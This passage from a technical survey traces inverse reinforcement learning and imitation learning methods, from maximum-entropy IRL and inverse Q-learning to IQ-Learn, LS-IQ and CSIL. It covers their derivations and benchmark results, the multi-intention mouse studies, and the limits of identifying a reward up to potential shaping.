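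Abbeel and Ng's algorithm needed a mixture of two policies to imitate the alternating expert in the two-state world, but the maximum-entropy solution is a single policy that picks B as its next state with probability 2/3 at every step. This policy also matches the averages of $4/3$ and $2/3$, but it sometimes stays where it is, while the expert moved every time. With features that describe only the states, the method matches how much time the expert spends in each state but not how often it takes each action.

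The algorithm fits the weights by repeating three steps. It solves the soft Bellman equation for the current reward, calculates how often the resulting policy would encounter each feature, and raises the weights of features that the expert encountered more often than the policy would. Ziebart and colleagues applied this to taxi drivers' routes in Pittsburgh and, according to Rawat and Rust, correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes they had held back for testing.

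Kang proves that the economists' model and the maximum-entropy model have the same action values and the same policy if the shocks average zero and the entropy bonus has a matching scale. An observer could not then tell the models apart from any record of states and actions. However, the models differ on why the agent varies its behaviour. In the economists' model, it responds to considerations that the observer cannot see. In the maximum-entropy model, it gains something from acting unpredictably, though Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about unpredictability for its own sake. In Ramachandran and Amir's model, the variation is error. An observer cannot tell from the frequencies alone whether a driver who sometimes takes the slower road has an errand to run, likes variety or has missed a turn.

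### Fitting without repeated planning

Maximum-entropy methods must re-solve the decision problem after every change to the weights. To avoid this, Sharma, Kitani and Groeger (2017) used the Hotz–Miller estimator in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Choice Probabilities*. Given the observed frequencies, the state values are a linear function of the reward, so the algorithm inverts one large matrix at the start and each later step needs only a multiplication.

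On a grid of 128 by 128 squares, 50 rounds of Sharma and colleagues' method took 3,119 seconds, compared with 15,062 for the maximum-entropy method. The speed advantage grew with the discount factor, because planning takes longer when the distant future matters more. But the faster method needed more demonstrations, as expected of a method that relies on the raw frequencies of actions in every state. In a test with neural networks, it matched the expert after about 40 trajectories, while the maximum-entropy method needed about 20.

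Another way to avoid planning is to learn the values before the reward. Li and Burdick (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces via Function Approximation*, trained a function $f(s)$ to represent a state's reward plus its discounted future value. Averaging $f$ over the possible next states gives the action values. Logit choice turns these into probabilities for the recorded actions, and the inverse Bellman equation gives the reward. As with a classifier's scores, any $f$ is consistent with some reward, so training does not require solving a decision problem.

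Li and Burdick designed the method to measure how spinal stimulation changes the movements of patients with spinal cord injuries. They also tested it on small artificial grids with a known reward. As training continued, the recorded actions became steadily more likely under the model, but the accuracy of the estimated reward peaked partway through.

### A linear system for each state

Kalweit, Werling and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints*, combined the log-ratio identity with Q-learning. Their model-based algorithm, inverse action-value iteration, gets the reward directly from the choice probabilities. For each action, define

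$$\eta(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

By the log-ratio identity and the Bellman optimality equation, the difference between two rewards in a state must equal the difference between their $\eta$ terms. Averaging over all the alternatives to $a$ gives one equation per action:

$$r(s,a)=\eta(s,a)+\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b\neq a}\big[r(s,b)-\eta(s,b)\big].$$

With $n$ actions, each state has a system of $n$ linear equations, which least squares can solve. The equations depend on the values of the next states, so the algorithm works backwards. In states where every action ends the task, there is no future value, and differences in reward equal differences in log probability. After finding the rewards and action values there, the algorithm moves to the states one step earlier. A single pass is enough if the states have a clear order, but if the agent can return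 to earlier states, the algorithm repeats the calculation until the estimates stop changing.

Kalweit and colleagues write that this can recover the true reward, but their proof shows that one equation in each state is redundant. The equations therefore determine only the differences between rewards in a state, and a standard solver returns the solution in which each state's rewards average zero. Suppose an agent in the two-state world chooses by logit choice from the true $Q^*$, moving from A 62% of the time and staying in B 82% of the time. The algorithm then assigns rewards of 0.125 to moving from A, −0.125 to staying there, 0.625 to staying in B and −0.625 to leaving. These rewards reproduce the agent's frequencies exactly, but the true rewards are 0, 0, 1 and 0. Moving from A now has an immediate reward, although its only real benefit is that it leads to B.

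The sampled version, inverse Q-learning, needs no transition probabilities. It estimates the expert's action probabilities by counting how often the expert takes each action in each state. After every recorded transition, it updates three tables, which hold the discounted best value after each action, the reward and the action values. It needs the first table because the reward equation compares all the actions in a state, but a transition shows the outcome of only one. The deep version replaces the tables with neural networks and the counts with a classifier that predicts the expert's action.

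### Logit choice with a hard maximum

Kalweit and colleagues use logit choice for the present action but the ordinary maximum for the future. Such an agent chooses randomly at every step but always expects to choose perfectly from the next step onward. Ramachandran and Amir's model has the same inconsistency, as does the version Li and Burdick tested, though Li and Burdick mention the soft value as an alternative. Kalweit and colleagues describe their assumption as an approximation that maximises entropy only locally, at each step.

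The approximation can lead an observer to infer a preference that the agent doesn't have. Suppose a traveller can go left, to a single route, or right, to a junction with two routes, and all three routes have the same total reward. Without discounting, a logit agent with soft values takes each route a third of the time, so it goes right twice as often as left. An observer who uses the maximum would conclude that going right is worth $\log 2$ more and assign it extra reward, although going right only offers more routes. Rawat and Rust describe the same problem as a bias in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning towards paths with fewer branches. IQ-Learn, which appeared a year after Kalweit and colleagues' paper, uses the soft value throughout.

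The mismatch matters less when one action is far better than the rest, because the soft value is then close to the maximum. It matters more when the number of reasonable actions varies between states.

### Objectworld and lane changes

Kalweit and colleagues tested their algorithms on Objectworld, a common benchmark in which the reward on a grid depends on the distance to objects of certain colours. Their grid had 32 by 32 squares and 50 objects, with five actions and a 30% chance that a move went in a random direction. The algorithms learned from 1.7 million transitions whose action frequencies matched the expert's true probabilities. They measured error as the value that the learned policy loses under the true reward.

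| Method | Lost value | Time to converge |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse action-value iteration (uses the transition probabilities) | 0.09 | 1.77 minutes |
| Inverse Q-learning (sampled) | 1.47 | 21.06 minutes |
| Maximum entropy | 11.58 | 8.08 hours |
| Maximum entropy with one planning step per round | 4.33 | 12.2 hours |

The maximum-entropy methods are much slower because they plan again in every round. The accuracy figures are less informative, because the simulated expert followed logit choice over the ordinary $Q^*$, exactly as Kalweit and colleagues assume, whereas maximum-entropy methods assume soft values. The maximum-entropy method in the table also requires a reward that is linear in the features, and Objectworld's reward is not.

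With only 8 to 256 short trajectories, a maximum-entropy method with a neural network generalised better than the new methods, because these had to estimate a separate set of frequencies for every square. The new methods did better only with more than 256 trajectories.

The driving test used a simulated three-lane motorway. The demonstrator was a deep Q-network that had learned to change lanes without a keep-right rule, and the learner had to imitate it on roads with one. Kalweit and colleagues added a second action-value function that uses the learned reward but takes the maximum over permitted actions only. The learner then picks the permitted action with the highest value under this function.

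After training on 50,000 samples, the learner drove only slightly slower than the demonstrator. It never broke the rule, because the design removes forbidden actions from its choices. More importantly, it still overtook sensibly under a restriction the demonstrator had never faced. About 1,000 samples, or half an hour of driving, were enough for good performance.

Kalweit and colleagues also trained a constrained driver on the simulator's true reward, and it did much worse after the same number of rounds. They suggest that the learned reward is easier to learn from because it already includes long-term information. The two-state example supports this, because the algorithm also gave an immediate reward there to an action whose benefit came later. This helps when training a driver, but it also means that the learned reward is not the one the demonstrator was maximising.

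### Mice whose aims change

A thirsty mouse may want something else once it has drunk. Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, extended Kalweit and colleagues' method to animals whose goals change in this way. They assume that an animal has a small number of "intentions", which the observer cannot see. Each intention has its own reward, and the animal switches between intentions with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current one.

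The algorithm starts with a guess at the rewards and switching probabilities, then alternates between two steps. The first step uses the current values to estimate how probable each intention was at every moment. The second updates the switching probabilities and runs inverse Q-learning separately for each intention, on samples drawn according to those estimates. The researcher chooses the number of intentions.

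Zhu and colleagues compared this with dynamic inverse reinforcement learning, a maximum-entropy method by Ashwood and colleagues (2022) in which the reward changes smoothly over time. Their main data set came from mice in a dark labyrinth with 127 positions and one water port. Ten mice had restricted access to water beforehand and ten did not. The models learned from 80% of about 200 trajectories per group and predicted the rest.

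The switching model predicted the held-out actions better in both groups. Two intentions scored best on a statistical criterion that penalises extra parameters. In the water-restricted mice, one intention led straight to the water port and the other led back to the entrance. Zhu and colleagues named them "thirsty" and "tired". The thirsty intention dominated early in a trajectory and the tired one later, with few switches back. The other group had a similar "tired" intention and an "exploring" one, in which the mice lingered in the labyrinth.

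Zhu and colleagues conclude that sudden switches describe natural behaviour better than gradual change. Their model predicted behaviour better than the gradual-change model, but the two methods also solve the inverse problem differently. In a separate test on a simulated grid, their method did better even with a single intention, when neither model allowed any change. Part of its advantage may therefore come from the solver rather than the switching.

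The second data set came from nine mice that chose between a left and a right spout, only one of which gave water. The water changed sides once a mouse was choosing correctly often enough. Here Zhu and colleagues used the sampled version and defined the state as the last three choices and their outcomes. The criterion allowed two or three intentions, and they picked three because these were easier to interpret biologically:

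- In "exploitation", a mouse stayed with a spout that had just given water and switched after a failure, which is the best strategy for this task. It was correct on 86% of trials.
- In "disengaged", it stayed after a success but chose about evenly after a failure, and was correct on 64%.
- In "exploration", it switched sides whatever had just happened, and was correct on 56%. This usually lasted only a few trials, soon after the water had moved.

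A model with several intentions predicted the mice's choices much better than a model with one, but the intentions' names are the researchers' interpretations of patterns in the inferred policies. A mouse that returns to the labyrinth's entrance may be tired or may feel safer there, and a reward for going to the entrance fits both explanations. A mouse in the "exploration" pattern may be gathering information or may simply tend to alternate.

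*Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the switching model to people playing repeated public good games, in which players decide how much to contribute to a shared pot and often care about more than their own payoff. *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (2025) proposes an efficient way to solve the inner problem for simple repeated choices like the two-spout task.

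Inferred rewards can be checked against brain recordings. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analysed 159 sequences of behaviour, such as grooming and sniffing, from mice that moved freely without any set reward. It compared the rewards inferred from this behaviour with dopamine measured at the same time. In earlier work, a simulated agent that used the dopamine signal as its reward had reproduced the mice's behaviour, so a correct method should infer rewards that resemble the signal. The paper reports that behaviour alone can reveal features of the dopamine signal, including its variability. A match with dopamine is stronger evidence about motives than a good prediction of the next action, though it depends on dopamine being a fair measure of what the animals found rewarding.

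## Inverse soft Q-learning (2019–2024)

Kalweit and colleagues' method needs action frequencies, which can't be estimated from a short log when the states are camera images or a robot's joint angles. Adversarial imitation learning avoids this problem by comparing a sample of the expert's behaviour with a sample of the learner's. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced the best-known version, GAIL. GAIL trains the learner to match how often the expert takes each action in each state, rather than the expert's averages on a few chosen features, as Abbeel and Ng's method did. This frequency, with later steps counting for less, is called the occupancy measure, written $\rho_E$ for the expert and $\rho_\pi$ for a learner with policy $\pi$.

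The survey *Imitation Learning* (2021) describes GAIL as alternating between two steps. It first collects trajectories from the learner and trains a classifier, the discriminator, to distinguish them from the expert's. It then improves the learner by reinforcement learning, with a reward computed from the discriminator's output. Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2019) show in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching* that a perfect discriminator would give the reward $\log(\rho_E/\rho_\pi)$, which is positive for whatever the learner does less often than the expert and negative for whatever it does more often.

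This reward goes out of date as soon as the learner changes, so every round needs new interaction with the environment. The alternation can also fail completely. In a car-racing game with image inputs, a version of GAIL scored −66, about the same as random driving, while plain behavioural cloning scored 698 and the expert 704.

### Constant rewards

Those racing scores come from Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2019), in *SQIL*, who dropped the discriminator. Their method, soft Q imitation learning, runs forward Q-learning with rewards that never change. Every expert transition has a reward of 1 and every transition the learner collects has a reward of 0. Training minimises

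$$\underset{\text{expert}}{\text{mean}}\big(Q(s,a)-[1+\gamma V_{\text{soft}}(s')]\big)^2+\underset{\text{learner}}{\text{mean}}\big(Q(s,a)-[0+\gamma V_{\text{soft}}(s')]\big)^2,$$

where $V_{\text{soft}}$ is the soft value, and the learner acts by logit choice. Because values spread backwards through the transitions, an action that leads back to the expert's states gains value even if the expert never took it.

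To test this, Reddy and colleagues started the car at right angles to the track, a position that never occurred in the demonstrations. SQIL turned back onto the road and scored 375, against 480 for the expert. Behavioural cloning tended to drive straight ahead into the grass and scored −45.

SQIL is closely related to RCAL. Reddy and colleagues began with a logit version of RCAL, which adds a squared penalty on the implied reward to the behavioural-cloning loss. They showed that the gradient of this penalised loss is proportional to the sum of SQIL's gradient and a term that lowers the soft value of the starting state. On a moon-landing game with an unfamiliar starting position, SQIL landed successfully 89% of the time and the penalised version 66%, although Reddy and colleagues had expected the two methods to perform about equally. SQIL's success rate fell to 41% with a discount factor of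 zero, which removes the dynamics, and to 12% without the learner's own transitions.

When a SQIL learner successfully copies the expert's behaviour, its own transitions enter the data with a reward of 0, which lowers the average reward for that behaviour. The average stays at 0.5 or more because half of each training batch comes from the expert. Garg and colleagues object that the target still shifts with the sampling, so training has no fixed point. Reddy and colleagues stopped training once the loss levelled off, and they had no proof that SQIL matches the expert's behaviour even with unlimited demonstrations.

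### Removing the learner's samples

Kostrikov and colleagues kept GAIL's aim of matching the expert's occupancy but rewrote the objective so that it needs no new samples from the learner. Their method, ValueDICE, starts from a standard formula for the divergence between the two occupancies. The formula contains a function $x(s,a)$ averaged over the learner's behaviour, which is the part that requires interaction. They replaced it with a difference between successive values,

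$$x(s,a)=\nu(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nu(s',a')\big],$$

where $a'$ is the learner's action in the next state. Added up along a trajectory with discounting, each value cancels against the one before it, and only $\nu$ at the first step remains. The observer then needs just the expert's transitions and a set of starting states.

The fitted $\nu$ is an action-value function for the reward $\log(\rho_\pi/\rho_E)$, so the policy is trained to choose actions with low $\nu$. Training is still adversarial, because $\nu$ minimises an objective that the policy maximises.

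The objective also contains the logarithm of an average, which biases gradients computed from small batches. Kostrikov and colleagues found that correcting the bias made a negligible difference in their tests. Sun, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *SoftDICE for Imitation Learning*, repeat the objection and add that the substitution relies on an assumption that rarely holds in training. *Deterministic and Discriminative Imitation (D2-Imitation)* (2021) tested ValueDICE on demonstrations from several kinds of trained agent and found that it could fail to learn the expert's policy, depending on which kind produced them.

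### Four steps to a single maximisation

IQ-Learn, the method of Garg and colleagues, uses the same cancellation but also removes the contest. It starts from the game behind GAIL:

$$\max_{r}\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[r(s,a)]-\big(\mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[r(s,a)]+H(\pi)\big)-\psi(r).$$

The reward $r$ is chosen to make the expert score higher than the learner. The policy $\pi$ is chosen to close this gap by collecting reward, with a bonus $H(\pi)$ for acting unpredictably. The penalty $\psi(r)$ keeps the reward from growing without limit.

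The second step replaces the reward with an action-value function, using the inverse Bellman equation for the learner's policy:

$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V^\pi(s')],\qquad V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)-\log\pi(a\mid s)\big].$$

For a fixed policy, this relation is one-to-one, so searching over $Q$ is equivalent to searching over rewards. This also simplifies the learner's side of the game. At each step, the learner's expected reward plus its bonus equals $V^\pi(s)$ minus the expected discounted value of the next state. These terms cancel along a trajectory, as in ValueDICE, and leave $(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[V^\pi(s_0)]$, which depends only on the starting state $s_0$.

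Third, the best policy for a given $Q$ is logit choice, $\pi_Q(a\mid s)\propto\exp Q(s,a)$, so finding it requires no search. Under this policy, $V^\pi$ becomes the soft value.

Putting the policy back into the game leaves a maximisation over $Q$ alone:

$$\max_Q\;\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\Big[\phi\big(Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}V_{\text{soft}}(s')\big)\Big]-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[V_{\text{soft}}(s_0)\big].$$

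Here $\phi(r)$ is the reward minus its penalty. Garg and colleagues prove that if $\phi$ never decreases, this objective is concave, so any local maximum is also a global maximum. Different penalties correspond to different measures of distance between the two occupancies. For example, limiting the size of the reward gives total variation, and penalising its square gives the chi-square divergence.

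Most of their experiments use the chi-square version. With $r_Q$ for the implied reward, it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[r_Q(s,a)]-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[V_{\text{soft}}(s_0)]-\frac{1}{4\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\big[r_Q(s,a)^2\big],$$

where a larger $\alpha$ means a weaker penalty. This $\phi$ does decrease once the reward exceeds $2\alpha$. Garg and colleagues show that there is still only one solution, but the objective is less well behaved away from it.

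### What pushes values up and down

The first term raises $Q$ for the expert's actions. The second lowers the soft value of the starting states, which includes every action available there. The effect on later states is easier to see after applying the cancellation to the expert's own trajectories, which turns the first two terms into

$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\big[Q(s,a)-V_{\text{soft}}(s)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\big[\log\pi_Q(a\mid s)\big].$$

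This is the behavioural-cloning objective, as Kang also shows. In every state the expert visits, it raises the value of the expert's action and lowers the values of the other actions, as the maximum-likelihood update does. Next states therefore affect the exact objective only through the squared penalty. Like RCAL, IQ-Learn is a classifier plus a penalty on the implied reward, but it uses logit choice where RCAL uses a margin.

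Completing the square shows how close IQ-Learn is to forward learning. Since $r-r^2/4\alpha=\alpha-(r-2\alpha)^2/4\alpha$, the expert's part of the objective is a forward soft Q-learning loss in which every expert transition has a reward of $2\alpha$. When $\alpha=0.5$, this reward is 1, as in SQIL. The table compares one training update of each kind.

| Line of the update | Forward soft Q-learning | IQ-Learn |
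|---|---|---|
| Draw a batch | Transitions with rewards | Expert transitions without rewards and, online, the learner's own |
| Value the next state | $V_{\text{soft}}(s')$ | $V_{\text{soft}}(s')$ |
| Combine with $Q$ | Error: $Q(s,a)-r-\gamma V_{\text{soft}}(s')$ | Implied reward: $r_Q=Q(s,a)-\gamma V_{\text{soft}}(s')$ |
| Loss on the action taken | The squared error | $-r_Q+r_Q^2/4\alpha$, for expert transitions only |
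| Loss on the state as a whole | None | $V_{\text{soft}}(s)-\gamma V_{\text{soft}}(s')$, averaged over the batch |
| Choose actions | In proportion to $\exp Q$ | In proportion to $\exp Q$ |

Garg and colleagues implemented the change by adding about 15 lines of code to existing programs. The fifth line estimates the starting-state term from whole trajectories, because using only the starting states led the network to overfit them. When actions are continuous, such as the forces on a robot's joints, a program can't add up $\exp Q$ over every action, so IQ-Learn trains a separate policy network to approximate logit choice, as the forward method soft actor-critic does.

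### Results with few demonstrations

The offline tests used three small control tasks, with 1 to 15 expert trajectories and no access to the environment. Garg and colleagues kept only every 5th or 20th step of each trajectory. With one trajectory, IQ-Learn matched the expert on Acrobot, a task of swinging up a two-part pendulum, and came close on balancing a pole. It clearly beat behavioural cloning, ValueDICE and two other offline methods. When the researchers set the discount factor to zero on the pole task, training became unstable and performance decayed.

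The online tests used simulated walking and running robots. The table gives average returns after training on a single demonstration.

| Task | GAIL | ValueDICE | IQ-Learn | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,253 | 3,312 | 3,546 | 3,533 |
| Half-Cheetah | 3,080 | 3,836 | 5,077 | 5,098 |
| Walker | 4,014 | 3,843 | 5,134 | 5,275 |
| Ant | 2,299 | 1,806 | 4,363 | 4,700 |
| Humanoid | 233 | 645 | 5,227 | 5,313 |

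IQ-Learn's lead over ValueDICE and behavioural cloning is largest on Humanoid, the most complex body. Even with ten demonstrations, ValueDICE scored 2,001 and behavioural cloning 2,057, while IQ-Learn scored 5,288.

With 20 demonstrations, IQ-Learn scored below the expert in the Atari games Pong (19 against 21), Breakout (320 against 376) and BeamRider (3,025 against 4,295), but above the expert in Q*bert (12,940 against 11,496). It needed about 300,000 steps of play. On a scale from random play to the expert's level, its scores were three to seven times SQIL's. GAIL and ValueDICE were still near random after a million steps.

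These are strong imitation results, but the experts were all trained programs. The robot experts were trained with soft actor-critic, which maximises reward plus an entropy bonus, as IQ-Learn assumes experts do. People make different kinds of mistakes, and none of these tests measured how well the method handles them.

### How close the recovered rewards are

Garg and colleagues also compared the implied rewards with the true ones. The correlation was 0.99 on the pole task and on Hopper, 0.92 on the moon-landing game, 0.86 on Half-Cheetah and 0.67 on Pong. On Hopper, the correlation was 0.90 for GAIL's rewards and 0.72 for SQIL's.

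The Hopper comparison used total reward per episode, and a high correlation between totals does not by itself show that a method has recovered the true reward. Episodes that look more like the expert's usually also earn more, so a reward for copying the expert would correlate with the true reward too. SQIL, for example, uses only a constant reward for matching demonstrations, yet its correlation was 0.72.

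The two-state world gives a more direct test. Take the logit agent from the previous section, whose only reward is 1 for staying in B, and let it start in A. With unlimited data and a very weak penalty, IQ-Learn reproduces its action frequencies exactly but gives these rewards:

| State and action | Frequency | True reward | IQ-Learn's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 41% | 0 | −0.26 |
| A, move | 59% | 0 | 0.02 |
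| B, stay | 79% | 1 | 0.46 |
| B, move | 21% | 0 | −0.82 |

The correlation with the true reward is about 0.79 when weighted by how often the agent takes each action. But leaving B now looks bad in itself, even though the agent only loses the reward for staying.

The discrepancy arises because the penalty makes IQ-Learn return, among the rewards that explain these frequencies, the one with the smallest average square on the expert's transitions. More generally, Kang notes that IQ-Learn fits a policy and a consistent reward, but does not identify a unique reward without a further condition, such as fixing the reward of one action in each state. Garg and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, that their rewards depend on the environment's dynamics and so do not transfer easily to a new environment.

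### Values without a limit

In the chi-square version, the best reward for a given learner is $2\alpha(1-\rho_\pi/\rho_E)$. This is at most $2\alpha$ but has no lower limit, because $\rho_E$ is zero for anything the expert never does.

In the two-state world, for example, the deterministic expert moves to B and stays there. It never stays in A or moves from B, so the squared penalty doesn't apply to those actions, and lowering their values always improves the objective. With a table of values, training would push both values towards minus infinity, while the values of the expert's own actions settle at 0. The implied reward is then 0 for copying the expert and increasingly negative for anything else.

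Garg and colleagues ran into instability on the robot tasks, and responded by penalising the squared reward on the learner's transitions as well as the expert's. This worked, but the theory above covers only a penalty on the expert's transitions. Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023), in *LS-IQ*, analysed the version that people actually run. They found that it compares the expert with an equal mixture of expert and learner, a divergence that cannot exceed a fixed limit. The best reward becomes

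$$r^*(s,a)=\frac{1}{c}\cdot\frac{\rho_E(s,a)-\rho_\pi(s,a)}{\rho_E(s,a)+\rho_\pi(s,a)},$$

where $c$ is the strength of the penalty. It always lies between $-1/c$ and $1/c$.

They also proved that, apart from the entropy term, this is the same as fitting the implied reward by least squares to $1/c$ on the expert's transitions and $-1/c$ on the learner's. The practical version of IQ-Learn is therefore very close to SQIL, except that its fixed rewards have opposite signs, whereas SQIL uses 1 and 0.

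Because the changed penalty depends on the learner's policy, logit choice on $Q$ is also no longer the exact best response, and the third step of the derivation fails. Al-Hafez and colleagues restored this step by training an extra function to account for the penalty. The correction had little effect in their experiments, which suggests that the gap in the theory was not what limited IQ-Learn's performance.

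### When episodes end

IQ-Learn sets the value of everything after the end of an episode to zero, which may be better or worse than the value of continuing. Suppose a learner's reward is −1 per step and $\gamma=0.99$. Continuing forever is worth −100, so the learner has an incentive to end the episode, for example by falling over. If the rewards are positive, the learner has the opposite incentive and may avoid finishing a task.

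Al-Hafez and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a point that had to reach a green area while avoiding a red one. Entering the red area ended the episode. The IQ-Learn agent did not reach the goal consistently. Their method, LS-IQ, treats the end of an episode as a state that earns $1/c$ per step forever if the expert reached it, or $-1/c$ if the learner did. With this change, the agent solved the task.

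Reddy and colleagues had considered the same objection to SQIL, which also assumes a reward of zero after an episode ends. They tested it on tasks where ending is always bad, such as walking, and tasks where success requires it, such as landing, and concluded that SQIL was not sensitive to this choice. However, a variant of IQ-Learn that computes the learner's expected reward directly did badly on Walker, Hopper and a simulated Atlas robot, where a fall can end the episode early. Al-Hafez and colleagues suggest that the variant that uses the cancellation suffers less because it treats every state the learner visits as a starting state.

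LS-IQ also clips its target values to the range that the fixed rewards allow. It trains the value of every expert action towards the highest possible value, $1/(c(1-\gamma))$, instead of a target that depends on the next state. This fixed target significantly improved performance, but it is justified only by intuition, and its bias has not been measured.

The same change makes the values less informative about the expert's aims. With $c=1$ in the two-state world, moving from A and staying in B would both have a target of 2, although their true values are 1 and 2. The values give the learner a reason to return to the expert's path, but they no longer show which part of it the expert was trying to reach.

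Al-Hafez and colleagues compared LS-IQ with GAIL, a variant of GAIL, SQIL and IQ-Learn on six robot tasks, with 1, 5, 10 and 25 demonstrations. LS-IQ matched or beat them all. When the demonstrations contained no actions, LS-IQ used a second network to guess each action from the states before and after it, and did nearly as well. IQ-Learn's method for learning without actions, which substitutes the learner's actions in the expert's states, performed poorly in this comparison.

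### Starting from a cloned policy

In *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (2023), Watson, Huang and Heess started IQ-Learn from a policy that already imitated the expert fairly well. They found that the policy quickly forgot what it had learned, because the initial rewards were random.

Their own method, CSIL, obtains the reward from the cloned policy instead. It has three steps:

1. Train a policy $\pi_1$ by behavioural cloning, in such a way that it acts almost at random in states unlike the expert's.
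2. Fix the reward at $\sigma\log\big(\pi_1(a\mid s)/p(a\mid s)\big)$, where $p$ is the uniform random policy and $\sigma$ is the scale of logit choice.
3. Improve the policy on this reward by soft reinforcement learning with a smaller scale, so that it acts less randomly.

The reward is positive for the expert's actions, negative for other actions in states the expert visits, and about zero in other states. Watson and colleagues call it coherent because the cloned policy is already optimal for it, so training starts with a consistent policy and reward, and the reward stays fixed.

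If the expert follows logit choice and the cloned policy is exact, this reward differs from the expert's only by potential shaping. Such shaping adds the discounted change in some function of the state and does not change the optimal policy. For the two-state logit agent, the reward is 0.46 for staying in B and 0.16 for moving from A. The reward for moving therefore includes part of B's future value, as in Kalweit and colleagues' method. Watson and colleagues accept this as a reasonable compromise, since recovering the true reward would require demonstrations from two environments or two discount factors.

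CSIL was first tested on small grid problems with known dynamics. In one, the learners trained in calm conditions and were then tested in wind that pushed them off course. In the wind, the expert scored 0.052, CSIL 0.044, and IQ-Learn and behavioural cloning 0.002 each. All three methods had matched the expert in calm conditions.

On the standard robot tasks, CSIL came close to the best of the other methods. Its advantage was clearest on a simulated robot hand with many joints, where the adversarial methods performed poorly and CSIL matched or beat behavioural cloning. Watson and colleagues traced IQ-Learn's difficulties there to unstable values for the expert's actions and a policy that never fitted those actions well. Learning from fixed records was much harder, and no method solved those tasks with few demonstrations.

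CSIL depends on how well the cloned policy works as a reward. It solved some complex tasks from a single demonstration even though the cloned policy was ineffective. But when behavioural cloning failed despite plenty of demonstrations, as when fitting a nut onto a peg from camera images, CSIL failed too. On goal-reaching tasks, its mostly positive rewards encouraged the robot to delay finishing, so Watson and colleagues shifted the rewards below zero.

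### IQ-Learn as a baseline

Researchers now use IQ-Learn mainly as a baseline or a component. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) tested it on Atari with a tenth of a demonstration that lasted only one life of the game, and it did not perform well. Garg and colleagues had used 20 full demonstrations, so the newer result doesn't contradict theirs, but it shows that IQ-Learn's success with a single demonstration on robot tasks does not extend to learning from images with even less data.

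*RIZE* (2025) keeps the reward implied by $Q$ but replaces the fixed penalty with one that adapts during training. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) uses IQ-Learn as its representative method of learning from demonstrations. Each action in its placement task has only one possible outcome, so the trained values give the implied reward without sampling noise.

*Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) adapts CSIL to fine-tune large behaviour models, which are first trained by imitation and may need further training on harder tasks.

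## What an action-value function reveals about the reward (1999–2026)

IQ-Learn, CSIL and the method of Kalweit and colleagues can each reproduce how often an agent in the two-state world takes each action, but they return different rewards, none of which is the true one. More data would not identify the true reward, because all these rewards lead to the same behaviour. How far an observer can narrow them down depends on how the agent turns values into choices and on whether the observer sees the agent in more than one situation.

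### When the expert is exactly optimal

The choices of an exactly optimal expert show only which actions are best. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe all the rewards that fit such choices. The observer can pick any number $\psi(s)$ as the value of each state. For each action, the quantity

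$$\psi(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\psi(s')$$

is then the reward if the action is optimal, and an upper limit on the reward if it is not. The true reward in the two-state world fits this description with values of 1 for A and 2 for B. So does the reward implied by the margin scores, 0.5 for the expert's actions and −0.5 for the others, with a value of 1 for both states. A log leaves even more open, because it does not show every optimal action in every state.

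### Logit choice leaves one free number per state

Under logit choice, the frequencies also determine how much better one action is than another, but not the overall level of the values in a state. That level corresponds to potential shaping of the reward, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) studied in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* as a way to guide a learner with extra rewards. Shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for going from $s$ to $s'$, where the potential $\Phi$ can be any function of the state. In the discounted sum along a trajectory, the added terms cancel except for $-\Phi$ of the first state. Every action value in a state therefore shifts by the same amount, and the best action doesn't change. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that shaping and multiplication by a positive number are the only changes guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies without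 further assumptions about the MDP.

Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that adding the potential to a forward learner's initial Q values can replace potential-based shaping rewards. The learner then makes the same updates as one that receives those rewards.

The proof that logit choice leaves exactly this freedom is short. With $\sigma=1$, the logit formula gives $Q(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)+V_{\text{soft}}(s)$. Now replace the soft value with any function $v(s)$ and define $Q_v(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)$. Its soft value is

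$$\log\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,e^{v(s)} = v(s),$$

because the probabilities add up to 1. By the soft inverse Bellman equation, $Q_v$ is therefore the soft action-value function for the reward

$$R_v(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s'),$$

and an agent with this reward behaves exactly as observed. If a second function is $v-\Phi$, its reward differs from $R_v$ by $\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, which is the average shaping term.

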